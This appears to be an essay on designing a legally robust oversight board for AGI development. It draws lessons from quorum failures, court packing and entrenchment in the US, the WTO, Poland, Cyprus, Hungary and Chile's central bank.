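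Trump had changed the membership of many boards before these rulings. Partnership for Public Service's *Dismantling Independence* counts 33 full-time federal boards and commissions. Seventeen protect members from dismissal without cause, and Trump had dismissed or tried to dismiss 20 members of 12 of those. Twenty-three have a party-balance rule, and he had dismissed or tried to dismiss 16 Democrats on 11 of those. (The two counts may overlap.) Nine boards had no opposition members left. Over the same period the Senate confirmed 12 new Republicans and no Democrats.

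A board can lose all its Democrats without breaking a party-balance rule, because the usual rule limits how many seats one party can hold but doesn't reserve any for the other. Three Republicans and two empty seats satisfy a cap of three out of five. Empty seats can also defeat a two-thirds voting rule if it counts only the votes cast, because those three members could then approve a model alone. If the rule counted all five seats, they would need a fourth vote. The Congressional Research Service lists supermajority voting among the ways Congress could still give the minority party a say. Because the President can now dismiss the minority's members, this would work only if the threshold counted every seat.

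A President might also ignore the cap and appoint a fourth member of his own party. Sharfman and Morgan's *The President Is Not Required to Appoint Officers of the Opposing Party* argues that if the Senate agreed, hardly anyone could challenge this in court. A Democrat whom the President passed over has no right to a nomination, and a company under investigation would have to prove that a board split 5–0 treated it differently from one split 3–2. Challenging a packed AGI board would be even harder, because it would mostly grant approvals. A developer that gets its approval has no reason to sue, and a US court would probably consider the risk to everyone else too general to count as an injury. Letting any board member sue would help only while some opponents remained on the board.

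Sharfman and Morgan also think the caps are unconstitutional. They argue that if Congress can't restrict whom the President removes, it can't use party membership to restrict whom he appoints. They wrote before *Slaughter*, which did not decide the point. The argument is weaker for appointments, because the Constitution expressly gives the Senate a role in them. *Myers v. United States* (1926), a precedent central to *Slaughter*, also accepted that Congress may set reasonable qualifications for office. Even so, party membership is harder to defend as a qualification than knowledge of nuclear safety.

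### A nuclear safety board with one member

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Hastings-Woodhouse uses as a model for appointing an AGI board, needs three of its five members for a quorum. It has not had all five since 2017, according to *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) by GAO, Congress's audit agency. It lacked a quorum from October 2023 to July 2024, and lost it again in January 2025 when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired. The acting chair, Thomas Summers, finished his term on 18 October 2025, leaving only Patricia Lee, whose term ends in October 2027, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum*.

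The statute, which the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2023) reprints, has two safeguards against this, and both failed. A member may stay on after a term ends only if leaving would cost the board its quorum. Summers couldn't stay because the board had already lost its quorum. The statute also lets the chair act without a quorum for up to a year, but the chair needs another member's agreement to make a recommendation or open an investigation. Summers was the only other member, so the chair could no longer do either once Summers left, about three months before the year ended.

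The board can no longer issue formal recommendations. Officials told GAO that it couldn't hold hearings either, although the statute allows fewer than three members to hold them. Before leaving, Summers delegated some powers to staff, including the power to require reports from the Energy Department, according to *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty 2025).

Those reporting requirements bind the department by statute. In an April letter, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) complained that seven reports and other promised responses were outstanding, and that some department officials had cited the missing quorum as the reason. The board reported no refusals of access to information in the first half of 2025 (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2025), but it listed eight for the first half of 2026 (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2026). The board also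 had to abandon some reviews, including one of the electrical testers that help protect nuclear explosives from stray current at a plant in Texas.

The vacancies may not have caused all of this. In 2018, when the board had four members, the department made similar claims about what it could withhold, and Congress amended the statute to overrule it. But a board that has one member and makes no formal recommendations is easier to ignore. The White House still had not nominated enough members in November 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026). Later that month, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported that the dispute over access to Nevada's nuclear site was continuing.

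### One government's veto at the WTO

An international board can run out of members if one government can block appointments. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body heard appeals in trade disputes. Its founding agreement set its size at seven members, with three hearing each case, and required governments to appoint members by consensus. The United States blocked a reappointment in 2016 and all appointments from 2017. It objected that the body had exceeded its powers and that members were finishing cases after their terms ended.

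On 10 December 2019, the terms of two of the last three members of the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body expired, and it could no longer hear new appeals. A government that loses a case can now appeal to a body with no members, which stops the ruling from taking effect. The EU, China and other members set up a voluntary arbitration system in 2020 to fill the gap, but it binds only the governments that join.

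Requiring consensus for appointments gives every government strong protection against packing, but it also lets any government shut the board down by blocking appointments. An AGI treaty could require consensus for the first six months of a vacancy and then allow a vote by a large majority. Each government would have less protection against packing, but no single government could keep a seat empty.

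### Getting empty seats filled

Nuclear board members could once stay until a successor took office. Congress removed that rule in a 2019 act, according to the amendment history in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*. Officials told GAO that the aim was to replace members who worked badly together. Under the old rule, Summers could have stayed beside Lee, but the board would still have been one member short of a quorum. Such a rule can't keep a member who wants to retire, as Connery did. It also weakens the members who stay, because the President can replace them at any time, which gives them a reason not to annoy him.

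A deadline for nominations needs a penalty. The nuclear board's statute gives the President 180 days after a term ends to nominate someone or explain the delay to a Senate committee, and then requires a further report every 90 days. It sets no penalty for leaving the seat empty. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *The Inspector General's Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (2025) found that the Senate had received no formal nominations by that November.

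An AGI statute could forbid new training runs once a board seat has been empty for 180 days. If a nomination lifted the ban, the President could still keep the seat empty by naming someone the Senate would never accept. If only a confirmation lifted it, a Senate majority could halt the project by refusing every candidate.

Germany's approach of letting another body fill the seat would probably fail in the United States. The Constitution lets courts or heads of departments appoint only "inferior officers", who work under a superior. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that patent judges whose decisions no superior could review had too much power to be inferior officers. A board with the final say over AGI would have the same problem. Congress could let a senior official overrule the board, but that official would answer to the President.

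### Poland: a quorum larger than the court

Poland's constitution fixes the number of judges on its Constitutional Tribunal at 15 but leaves the quorum to ordinary law. In October 2015 the outgoing parliament elected five judges, two of them to seats that would not become vacant until after the new parliament met. The new majority, led by the Law and Justice party, elected five others to the same seats, and President Andrzej Duda swore in only those five. The Tribunal ruled that the outgoing parliament had validly filled three of the seats.

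In December the new majority raised the quorum for the most important cases from nine to 13. The Tribunal had ten undisputed judges, and its president soon let two of the newcomers hear cases, making 12. It could reach 13 only by seating someone whose election it considered invalid. The same act required a two-thirds vote to strike down a law in those cases and made the Tribunal hear cases in the order they arrived, which put challenges to new laws behind the backlog.

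On 9 March 2016 the 12 judges sat without the new quorum and struck down the act. The government refused to publish the judgment, arguing that 12 judges could not lawfully give one. The Tribunal president's term ended that December, and his successor admitted the three disputed judges. In *Xero Flor v. Poland* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that a panel including one of them was not a "tribunal established by law". By then the new majority had controlled the Tribunal for more than four years.

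### When a missing quorum stops the project

An empty board can either halt an AGI project or leave it unrestrained, depending on whether the project needs the board's approval to continue. Poland's Tribunal had to act to stop a law, so a higher quorum helped the government. The nuclear safety board is in an even weaker position, because by statute its failure to act may not delay the construction of a facility. In Hastings-Woodhouse's design, by contrast, the project can't continue without the board's approval.

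| | Project needs the board's approval | Project proceeds unless the board objects |
|---|---|---|
| No quorum | Project stops | Project continues |
| Higher quorum | Harder to approve a model | Harder to halt a model |
| Who gains from empty seats | Opponents of the project | A government that wants to press ahead |

The Congressional Research Service notes that a quorum rule gives the Senate some control, because refusing to confirm members can stop an agency from acting. It warns that quorum and supermajority rules can also slow an agency or leave it unable to act. The Partnership gives the example of two labour boards that lost their quorums for several months in 2025, so federal employees and private-sector workers could not get decisions on their cases while the government was making large changes to its workforce.

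A board can sometimes keep acting when it is short of members. The Consumer Product Safety Commission fell from five members to one after Trump dismissed three Democrats in May 2025 and a Republican resigned. The Partnership reports that the commission's full decision-making authority has been delegated to the remaining member, Peter Feldman, who has kept issuing safety standards and settling cases. An AGI statute should therefore forbid the board from delegating approvals but let it delegate the power to halt a model.

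Approving and halting could also require different numbers of votes. On a seven-seat board, for example, an approval might need five votes in favour, however many seats were empty, while any two members could suspend a training run for 30 days. A President who dismissed five opponents would have only two votes left, so he would need the Senate to confirm three loyal replacements before the board could approve anything. He couldn't install acting members, because the federal law on temporary appointments doesn't cover boards that run independent agencies. The Senate can also block recess appointments by holding brief sessions. But if his party controlled the Senate, he could have his five votes within weeks.

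Under this arrangement, ordinary vacancies could block approvals. If each seat were empty a fifth of the time, independently of the others, the board would have fewer than five members about 15 per cent of the time and could approve nothing. With exactly five members, any one of them could block an approval. The two-member suspension would also need a limit, such as one use per model, or two determined opponents could keep renewing it. A government that feared losing a race to a rival state might respond to a long stoppage by asking Congress to abolish the board.

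### Money, remit and rival bodies

A board with every seat filled can still run out of money, though a short funding gap need not end its oversight. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) reports that it continued its oversight during the lapse in federal funding for fiscal year 2026, while the Energy Department furloughed most of its federal nuclear security staff. An AGI board might be more vulnerable because it would need costly computing power to test models independently.

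Permanent funding protects a board only if someone requests the money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is funded through the Federal Reserve instead of annual appropriations, and the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024. In February 2025, the acting director Trump had installed requested no money for the next quarter. That July, Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half. An AGI board should therefore receive its money automatically. It could get a fixed share of the project's budget, though it would then have a financial reason to let the project grow.

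The body under oversight may also try to define the board's remit. On 10 March 2026, two senior Energy Department officials told field offices to withhold information from the nuclear safety board if they thought a request exceeded its authority, and to refer such requests to headquarters. They also barred staff from sharing draft safety standards. The board replied that the statute entitles it to whatever information it considers necessary. Although the officials were right that the board is advisory and has no authority over non-nuclear sites or the safety of the weapons themselves, their instructions let the department decide what information its overseer could see.

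An AGI project could avoid the board's review by classifying a training run as routine research, or by splitting it into parts that each fall below the computing threshold for review. The board should make the initial decision about what it may review, and the project should be able to appeal quickly to a court. The board might claim too much authority, but the project could challenge that openly. If the project made the initial decision instead, the board might never learn about a run that the project chose not to mention.

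A rival body can make the board irrelevant. Congress can divide an agency's powers among other agencies, and the executive can sometimes use powers that another agency already has. In May 2025 Trump ordered the Energy Department to authorise test reactors under its own authority, so their developers do not need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The order did not change the commission's five seats. If an AGI statute covered only one named project, the President could move the work to the armed forces or an intelligence agency. The approval requirement should therefore apply to any federal agency or contractor that trains a model above the threshold.

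## What rigidity costs when circumstances change

A rule that stops anyone from packing an AGI oversight board with extra seats also blocks additions the board needs. The board may then become unsuited to its task, as many governments say the IAEA's Board has while its 1999 enlargement awaits ratification. It may also stop working when nobody has the legal power to restart it. Or officials may find the rules intolerable and break them openly, which lets whoever breaks them choose what replaces them. Cyprus went from deadlock to an open breach in about a year.

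### Cyprus: a court nobody could lawfully repair

Cyprus became independent from Britain in August 1960, with a constitution meant to stop its Greek Cypriot majority from dominating the Turkish Cypriot minority. The Supreme Constitutional Court had one Greek Cypriot judge, one Turkish Cypriot judge and a neutral president from abroad. The High Court, which heard ordinary appeals, had two Greek Cypriots, one Turkish Cypriot and a neutral president with two votes.

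These rules were among the constitution's "basic articles", which nobody could amend. Changing any other article required the votes of two thirds of each community's members in the House of Representatives. The basic articles came from an agreement that Greece and Turkey made in Zurich in 1959, with no Cypriots taking part.

Cyprus's constitutional court stopped sitting in the summer of 1963, after its president resigned. That November Archbishop Makarios, the country's president, proposed 13 constitutional changes that would have ended the Turkish Cypriots' vetoes, as Stratilatis recounts in *The Doctrine of Necessity in Ibrahim, the Material Constitution of Cyprus*. Turkey rejected them. Fighting broke out in December, Turkish Cypriot officials withdrew from the state's institutions, and a plan to appoint a new president of the constitutional court in January collapsed. The High Court also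 lost its president at the end of May 1964.

In July the House, sitting without its Turkish Cypriot members, passed a law giving the work of both courts to a new Supreme Court of five to seven judges. Its first five members were the judges left on the old courts, and one of the two Turkish Cypriots among them became the court's president.

| Share of votes | Greek Cypriot | Turkish Cypriot | Neutral |
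|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Constitutional Court, 1960 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| High Court, 1960 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Supreme Court, 1964 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | None |

The merger gave one community the majority that the 1960 rules had denied it, without the appointment of a single new judge.

Soon after the new court was set up, prosecutors appealed to it against bail for a group of Turkish Cypriots accused of armed rebellion, and the defence lawyer objected that the court itself was unconstitutional. Three judges, all Greek Cypriots, rejected the objection in *The Attorney-General of the Republic v. Mustafa Ibrahim and Others* (1964). Justice Vassiliades had no doubt that the new law departed from the constitution's text, but the judges held that necessity justified it. Justice Josephides set four conditions: the necessity must be imperative, there must be no other remedy,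 the measure must be proportionate, and it must last only as long as the emergency.

Two features of the ruling would worry designers of an AGI board. The defence blamed the government for the breakdown and the government blamed the insurgents, but Vassiliades thought the cause didn't matter. If a court takes that view, a government can leave an AGI board's seats empty until the board stops working, then claim necessity as grounds for appointing a new one. The judges also set no end date, and the court that would decide whether the emergency was over had been created because of it.

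The Turkish Cypriot judges left in 1965, and the state has run without Turkish Cypriot participation ever since. According to Politis' *Doctrine of Necessity Still Underpins Cyprus State, 62 Years On*, legal scholars credit the doctrine of necessity with preserving the republic but worry about how long it has lasted. Stratilatis thinks the judges who applied the doctrine could have made it conditional on both communities later agreeing on a constitution as equals. Özersay (2004), in *The Excuse of State Necessity And Its Implications on the Cyprus Conflict*, objects that other countries relied on a Greek Cypriot court's ruling to treat the government as the lawful one established in 1960, although the two-community government had in practice disappeared.

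Britain, Greece and Turkey had guaranteed Cyprus's independence, territory and constitution by treaty. They didn't prevent the court's collapse or its replacement, and the treaty gave them no power to appoint a neutral judge. In July 1974 Greece's military government backed a coup by supporters of union with Greece. Turkey invaded five days later, citing a clause that let each guarantor act alone to restore the 1960 settlement, and Britain did not use force to stop either of them. The invasion helped prevent the union, which the treaty forbade, but it did not restore the constitution. Turkey has occupied more than a third of the territory ever since, as Polyviou (2021) notes in *The Cyprus Experience*. It would be safer to give a guarantor of an AGI board a narrow power to name an interim member than a general right to intervene.

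Rigidity was only part of the trouble in Cyprus. Many Greek Cypriots still wanted union with Greece, many Turkish Cypriots wanted partition, and both sides had armed groups. The constitution also let the president and vice-president fill the vacancy that had stopped the constitutional court, but it provided no lawful alternative once the two could no longer work together. Its emergency clause allowed certain individual rights to be suspended, but none of the rules about courts. Vassiliades blamed the drafters for "the sin of ignoring time and human nature".

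An AGI statute could provide for substitute board members. If the board lacked a quorum for 60 days, for instance, former members drawn by lot could serve until successors were appointed, with each appointing body keeping its usual share of the seats. A government that wanted a different majority would then struggle to argue that it had to change the board's size or selection rules to restore a quorum.

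### Do flexible constitutions last longer?

*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) covers 792 constitutions of independent states from 1789 to 2006, of which 192 were still in force. The average constitution lasted 17 years. Half had ended by age 18, and only 19 per cent reached age 50.

The study measured flexibility as the estimated chance that a constitution's procedure would produce an amendment in a given year, with other conditions held at their average. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70 per cent chance of reaching age 50, compared with 13 per cent for one a standard deviation harder to amend. If the risk were the same every year, the chance of losing a constitution within ten years would be 7 per cent for the flexible one and 34 per cent for the rigid one.

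Elkins and his co-authors argue that a president who finds a limit intolerable can amend a flexible constitution, but has to suspend or replace a rigid one. They also argue that a rigid constitution can do well while technology changes slowly and badly once the pace picks up. Germany's 1871 constitution devoted 11 of its 78 articles to railways and telegraphs.

This evidence supports a flexible AGI board less than it seems to, because a constitution can survive while a limit it contained does not. Presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia amended their constitutions to allow their own re-election, and those constitutions survived. Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela couldn't get amendments through the legislature, so they replaced the constitutions and gained longer terms. Mexico's one-term limit, by contrast, has held since 1917, which Elkins and his co-authors attribute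 to the constitution's great legitimacy.

An easily amended rule on the number of board seats might last for decades on paper while each new government changed the number. Under a rigid rule, anyone trying to pack the board would have to do something as conspicuous as replacing the constitution. The estimates also can't separate the effect of amendment rules from other differences between stable and unstable countries. Still, they suggest that designers should make a rule easy to change if the board will need to adapt it and it doesn't determine who controls the board.

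### Which rules AI could make obsolete

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. According to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that length is doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. Over T months it would grow by a factor of

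2^(T/3.6).

A two-year amendment process would span 6.7 doublings, or roughly a hundredfold increase. Germany's 87-day court amendment would span less than one doubling, and the almost four years that the US took to limit presidents to two terms would span about 13.

The doubling time itself looks fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10 per cent. A 10 per cent change in either direction would put the two-year increase between about 67-fold and 170-fold. One possible bias remains untested, which is that the people who set the times for the harder tasks may have been more skilled.

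It is less clear what the trend means for other work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found no useful evaluations among those that models designed for them. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the tasks models complete in real work at OpenAI and Google are far shorter than charts like METR's imply, and are lengthening more slowly. Progress could also speed up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is already accelerating Anthropic's research, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

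Even a hundredfold increase wouldn't make a seven-seat board obsolete, because the number of seats isn't directly connected to the length of a software task. Rules that describe the technology or assume a certain amount of work are more vulnerable. For example, a clause requiring ten years' experience of training large models would exclude someone who had spent three years studying how AI systems train their successors, a subject that barely existed ten years ago. A statute that named one project wouldn't cover a second one, and a board built for two projects might have too little to do if they merged.

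Members' time may run out first. Suppose one project trains two models a year, the board votes three times on each, and a member needs five days to study the safety case for each vote. That takes 30 days a year, which suits a part-time member. Two projects training six models each would take 180 days, close to a full-time job. At ten models each, the work would take 300 days, more than the working days in a year.

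Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose that AI developers publish how long they take to build a system alongside how long others need to check it. A widening gap would be a sign that the board was falling behind. The board could respond by hiring more staff, using AI to help with checking, or approving fewer models, none of which requires new seats. If the members themselves still ran out of time, there would be a legitimate case for adding seats, but someone trying to pack the board could make the same argument.

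Rules that divide power among people should go out of date much more slowly than technical rules. No advance in AI makes it safer for one appointer to fill most of the seats, for all the terms to end together, or for the government to lower the approval threshold on its own. Designers can lock these rules tightly and leave the technical ones easier to change.

### Keeping some rules easier to change

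The simplest way to do this is to set a high threshold for changing core rules, such as the number of seats and who fills them, and a lower one for changing the rest. Cyprus's constitution also had two levels, but it put the composition of the courts in the level that nobody could change. Norway allows constitutional amendments but slows them down, because they must be proposed soon after one general election and parliament can vote on them only after the next. Tom Ginsburg and James Melton credit the Norwegian constitution's flexibility for its 200-year life, according to The Local. Waiting for an election could span a dozen doublings on METR's trend, which suits the core rules but would be far too slow for updating a definition of expertise.

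An attacker would look for a lower-level rule they could change to get the same effect as changing a core one, as South Africa's government did when it remade the Senate. Redefining who counts as an expert could work this way, so the founding law should require the board's agreement to any new definition.

Sunset clauses force a new decision about whether to keep a rule. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution to expire after 19 years because he estimated that half the adults alive at any time would be dead by then. Nineteen years is also, by coincidence, the median lifespan of constitutions, according to *The Endurance of National Constitutions* by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton.

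An expiry date is risky because it reverses the effect of a supermajority rule. In a chamber of 100 with a two-thirds rule, 34 members can block any change to the board. If the board's rules expire and renewal also takes two thirds, the same 34 members can abolish them by refusing to renew. If renewal takes a simple majority, a hostile majority can end the rules by waiting for them to expire. The US law on independent counsels, who investigated senior officials, needed renewal every five years. Opposition from Republican senators stopped its renewal in 1992, during an investigation of the Reagan administration's arms sales to Iran. Congress revived the law in 1994 and let it lapse for good in 1999.

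An expiry date would be safer on departures from the core rules than on the rules themselves. For example, an emergency enlargement of the board could end after a year unless two thirds of the legislature renewed it. Blocking renewal would then protect the board by returning it to its original seats. Someone who used the enlargement to pack the board would still have a year to approve models, so the law should also require a majority of the original members for any approval during that time.

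A scheduled review sets a date for reconsidering the rules but leaves them in force if nobody agrees on a change. So someone who wants to pack the board gains nothing by blocking the review except keeping a rule that already suits them. They could instead capture the reviewers, or attach extra seats to a reform that everyone wants. Florida has a constitutional commission that meets every 20 years and can send proposals straight to the voters. The governor and the leaders of the two legislative chambers appoint 33 of its 37 members. In 2018 it combined a ban on offshore drilling with a ban on vaping in indoor workplaces, and voters had to accept or reject the two together. Reviewers of an AGI board should only be able to recommend changes, with a separate vote on each. They could meet every two years to examine qualifications and workload, but not the core rules.

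Temporary members could help with a sudden rise in work, but someone trying to pack the board might need them for only one vote. If their votes decided to release a model's weights, ending their terms a month later wouldn't bring the weights back. The government could also extend their terms by repeatedly declaring that the extra work had not ended. Temporary members could safely study safety cases and question the project's staff, but they shouldn't vote on approvals unless they are filling in for an absent member appointed by the same body.

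A range of sizes would let the board grow without an amendment, but whoever chooses the number within that range could use the spare seats to gain a majority. If the law allowed seven to nine members, a group with three votes out of seven could add two allies and hold five out of nine. To prevent this, the government and the opposition could each fill one of the two new seats, which would leave the group with four votes out of nine. A government might get around this by having a friendly party claim the opposition's seat, so the law would also need to define the opposition carefully.

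## Preventing the first faction to fill the board from keeping it

Locking in a board's rules can easily lock in its members too. A constitution that fixes an AGI board at seven seats treats every party alike, but if one party fills all seven before the clause takes effect, the next government cannot add members to balance them. The founding party then controls the board as fully as if it had packed it, without having changed or broken a rule.

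### How neutral rules favour the founders

The founders can favor their own faction most obviously by making the first appointments, but also by writing the qualifications for members. A neutral-sounding requirement that members have held a senior post at a leading AI developer would exclude most academics, civil servants and critics of the industry, even after the founders had left office. A requirement to hold a security clearance would let the executive, which issues clearances, reject candidates whom other bodies had chosen.

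The founders' choices also shape later amendments. *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse* argues that entrenching a law both prevents change and keeps any changes that do pass small. Suppose nine legislators each prefer a different minimum of industry experience for board members, from one year to nine. The founding law requires three years, and each legislator votes for whichever option is closer to their preference. If an amendment takes five votes, the legislators can raise the minimum to six years, because everyone who prefers five or more would choose six over three. If it takes six votes, they also need the legislator who prefers four, so they can raise the minimum only to four, even though five of the nine want at least five.

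### Why politicians tie their successors' hands

In *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989), the political scientist Terry Moe argued that a party creating an agency knows its opponents may one day run it. The party therefore writes detailed mandates, fixed terms and slow procedures that will be hard for them to redirect. The opponents, whose votes the party often needs, add their own restrictions to weaken the agency. Moe supported this with the histories of three US regulators. David Lewis similarly found that Congress protected new agencies created after 1946 from the President more often when the other party held the White House. On this account, the founders of an AGI board might knowingly accept a clumsy one as long as their rivals couldn't use it.

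Tom Ginsburg and Ran Hirschl offer different explanations of why politicians create strong courts. Ginsburg sees the courts as "insurance" for parties that don't know who will win the next election and want a referee who will protect the loser. He compared new constitutional courts in Taiwan, Mongolia and South Korea, and found the strongest in South Korea, where no party could expect to dominate. In Hirschl's account, "hegemonic preservation", an elite that expects to lose elections moves decisions to judges who share its views. His cases include South Africa, where the National Party accepted a bill of rights only as white minority rule was ending.

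The theories are hard to tell apart by motive, since a party can want both protection and influence. Their predictions about the first appointments differ more clearly. A party seeking insurance has reason to accept a balanced board, because it may need fair treatment from members its rivals also trust, whereas an elite trying to preserve its power needs a friendly majority.

The US Judiciary Act of 1801 fits Hirschl's account well. The Federalists passed it three weeks before Thomas Jefferson took office, after they had lost both the presidency and Congress. The act created 16 circuit judgeships, and President John Adams filled nearly all of them with Federalists. It would also have shrunk the Supreme Court by leaving its next vacancy unfilled, which would have denied Jefferson his first appointment there. The act served a respectable purpose too, since it spared the justices from travelling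 to hold circuit courts.

Jefferson's party repealed the Judiciary Act of 1801 the following year, which abolished the new judgeships even though the Constitution gives federal judges life tenure. Congress also cancelled the Supreme Court's next term, so the justices couldn't hear a challenge until 1803. They then upheld the repeal in *Stuart v. Laird* without deciding whether Congress could remove the judges this way. The Federalists' lasting gain came from filling an existing seat, because Adams had appointed John Marshall chief justice around the time the act passed, and Marshall served until 1835.

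Hungary's Fidesz party used a stronger lock. In 2010 it won about 53 per cent of the vote and 68 per cent of the seats, enough to write a new constitution alone. That constitution required a two-thirds vote to change the laws on many subjects, including elections and the courts. Fidesz also enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15 and lengthened their terms from nine years to twelve. A later government with 60 per cent of the seats would have had to keep those laws and work with officials Fidesz had chosen. But in April 2026 the Tisza party defeated Fidesz. The electoral system that had magnified Fidesz's victories helped give Tisza more than two thirds of the seats, enough to change the laws without Fidesz's votes.

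### How long a founding majority lasts

Staggered terms limit how long a founding faction can keep control, but the limit may be too long. Take a seven-seat board with 14-year terms, one of which ends every two years. To start the rotation, the first members serve 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 years. A faction that fills every seat at the start and wins no later appointment has four members left after six years and three after eight, so it keeps its majority for eight years. On a five-seat board with first terms of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years, it keeps its majority for six. In general, if a board has an odd number of seats, n, and one term ends every d years, the majority lasts

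d(n + 1)/2 years.

If approving a model takes two thirds of the seats, the faction loses its power to approve models on its own sooner, but it can block them for longer.

| Board the faction fills at the start | Can approve alone (two-thirds rule) | Has a majority | Can block approvals (two-thirds rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven seats | 6 years | 8 years | 10 years |
| Five seats | 4 years | 6 years | 8 years |

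A faction that gets only four of the seven seats can keep its majority as long as one that fills the whole board, if it gives its own members the four longest terms. The first of them then leaves after eight years. Drawing lots for the terms would largely remove this advantage. The first of the four would then leave after 3.2 years on average, and the chance of the majority lasting the full eight years would be one in 35. The first US senators drew lots in 1789 to decide whose terms would end after two, four and six years.

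These periods would be shorter if members resigned or died and opponents replaced them, and longer if the faction won some of the later appointments, as it might if it stayed in office.

A faction that filled every seat at the start of 2027 could keep its majority until 2033 on a five-seat board or 2035 on a seven-seat board. Many forecasters expect AGI before either date. On METR's trend, the length of tasks AI can complete would double 20 times in six years and nearly 27 times in eight, and even a much slower trend would bring large changes. Staggered terms would eventually give the other party its turn, as they do on a court or central bank, but that turn might come after the most important decisions.

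### Chile's central bank in 1989

Chile's military government faced this problem with its central bank and agreed to share the first board. General Augusto Pinochet had lost an October 1988 plebiscite on whether to stay in power, and Chileans would elect a new president in December 1989. That year the military junta, which then made the laws, passed an act making the bank independent of the government. The President would appoint five board members to staggered ten-year terms, with the Senate's approval.

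Juan Andrés Fontaine, an economist who helped draft the law that made Chile's central bank autonomous, traces the plan in *Banco Central Autónomo* (2022) to the 1980 constitution and a committee that first met in 1986. Inflation had averaged 36 per cent a year from the bank's creation in 1925 to 1980. The committee wanted to keep monetary policy away from politicians who benefited from short booms before elections. Delia Boylan gives a more political explanation in *Defusing Democracy*, arguing that outgoing authoritarian elites created independent central banks to protect their interests from democratic successors.

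The opposition coalition, the Concertación de Partidos por la Democracia, held the same view as Boylan at the time. In *Sobre la Ley Orgánica del Banco Central* (1989), it complained that Pinochet's appointees would have a majority throughout the next presidential term. If Pinochet had filled all five seats that December, his majority would have lasted until December 1995, past the end of that term in March 1994. The coalition accepted the goal of a stable currency and a highly expert bank, but it wanted the next government to have the larger share of the board, and it promised to replace the law.

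After high-level negotiations, the government and the opposition each chose two members of the Central Bank of Chile's board and agreed on the chair, according to Country Studies' *The Central Bank and Monetary Policy*, which draws on the US Library of Congress. The bank's *Strategic Direction and Management* lists the first terms, starting with two years for the chair, Andrés Bianchi. Of the opposition's choices, Juan Eduardo Herrera had four years and Roberto Zahler eight. Of the government's, Enrique Seguel had six and Alfonso Serrano ten. Zahler had been one of the law's sharpest critics, arguing that it reflected the regime's distrust of democratic policymaking.

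Bianchi, the agreed chair, had the shortest term, so his seat opened in late 1991 and an ally of the new government could take it. Together with the opposition's two original choices, that would give the new government's side three of the five votes, four years earlier than if Pinochet had filled the board. Bianchi may have been less neutral than the deal implies, since the magazine that reprinted part of an article by Bianchi (2024) calls him an economist of the Concertación.

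The arrangement held for nearly 30 years. The Central Bank of Chile reported in its account of 2018 that one new member had joined every two years over that period, apart from replacements for members who resigned early. Bianchi recalls that the Concertación had promised to change the law at once if it won the election, but that nobody introduced a bill to do so. Fontaine credits the choice of a competent and varied first board with ending the suspicion that Pinochet wanted to prolong his power. Both men have an interest in this account, Fontaine as a drafter of the law and Bianchi as the first chair. But Zahler's record as a later head of the bank supports it, as Fontaine judges him to have been markedly independent.

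The elected government also kept some influence through its finance minister, who could attend board meetings, speak, and suspend a decision for up to 15 days unless the board unanimously insisted on it. An AGI statute could copy this delay, but it should apply only to approvals, since delaying an order to halt a model could be dangerous.

The Concertación may also have left the law alone because it lacked the votes. Changing it took four sevenths of each chamber. The coalition had won 22 of the 38 elected Senate seats, which would have been just enough if there had been no others. But the Senate also had nine unelected members, according to the ACE Project, a reference source on elections. With them included, changing the law took 27 votes, and confirming a new bank board member took 24, two more than the coalition had. A party may not introduce a bill it expects to lose, so the silence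 Bianchi describes is weaker evidence than it seems that the coalition was content with the law.

Chile's outgoing regime could share control of the bank because it had kept so much other power. Camila Vergara describes in *The Battle for Chile's Constitution* how the new president couldn't dismiss the commanders of the armed forces and police, and how a National Security Council of military officers monitored the civilian government. Each electoral district had two seats, and the leading list won both only if it got at least twice as many votes as the second. In a contest between two coalitions, one with just over a third of the vote could therefore take half the seats. President Ricardo Lagos negotiated an end to most of these protections in 2005, but the electoral system lasted another ten years.

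Founders of an AGI board may have no such protections elsewhere, and the board may control the asset they care about most. They would then give up far more by sharing it than Pinochet did by sharing the bank. The best time for a deal like Chile's is when the founders expect to lose office soon and their opponents can credibly threaten to undo whatever the founders build alone.

### Should adopting a lock be as hard as removing it?

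*Symmetric Entrenchment* (Rappaport and McGinnis, 2003) argues that an entrenched law is generally desirable only if it passed with the same supermajority that repeal requires. By that standard, a party with 55 seats in a chamber of 100 shouldn't be able to create a board by simple majority and require 67 votes to change it, because it could then block changes after the next election with only 34 seats. If creating the board also took 67 votes, the party would first have to persuade 12 opponents. The paper argues that the higher threshold for passage improves the law enough to compensate for the extra danger of making it hard to repeal.

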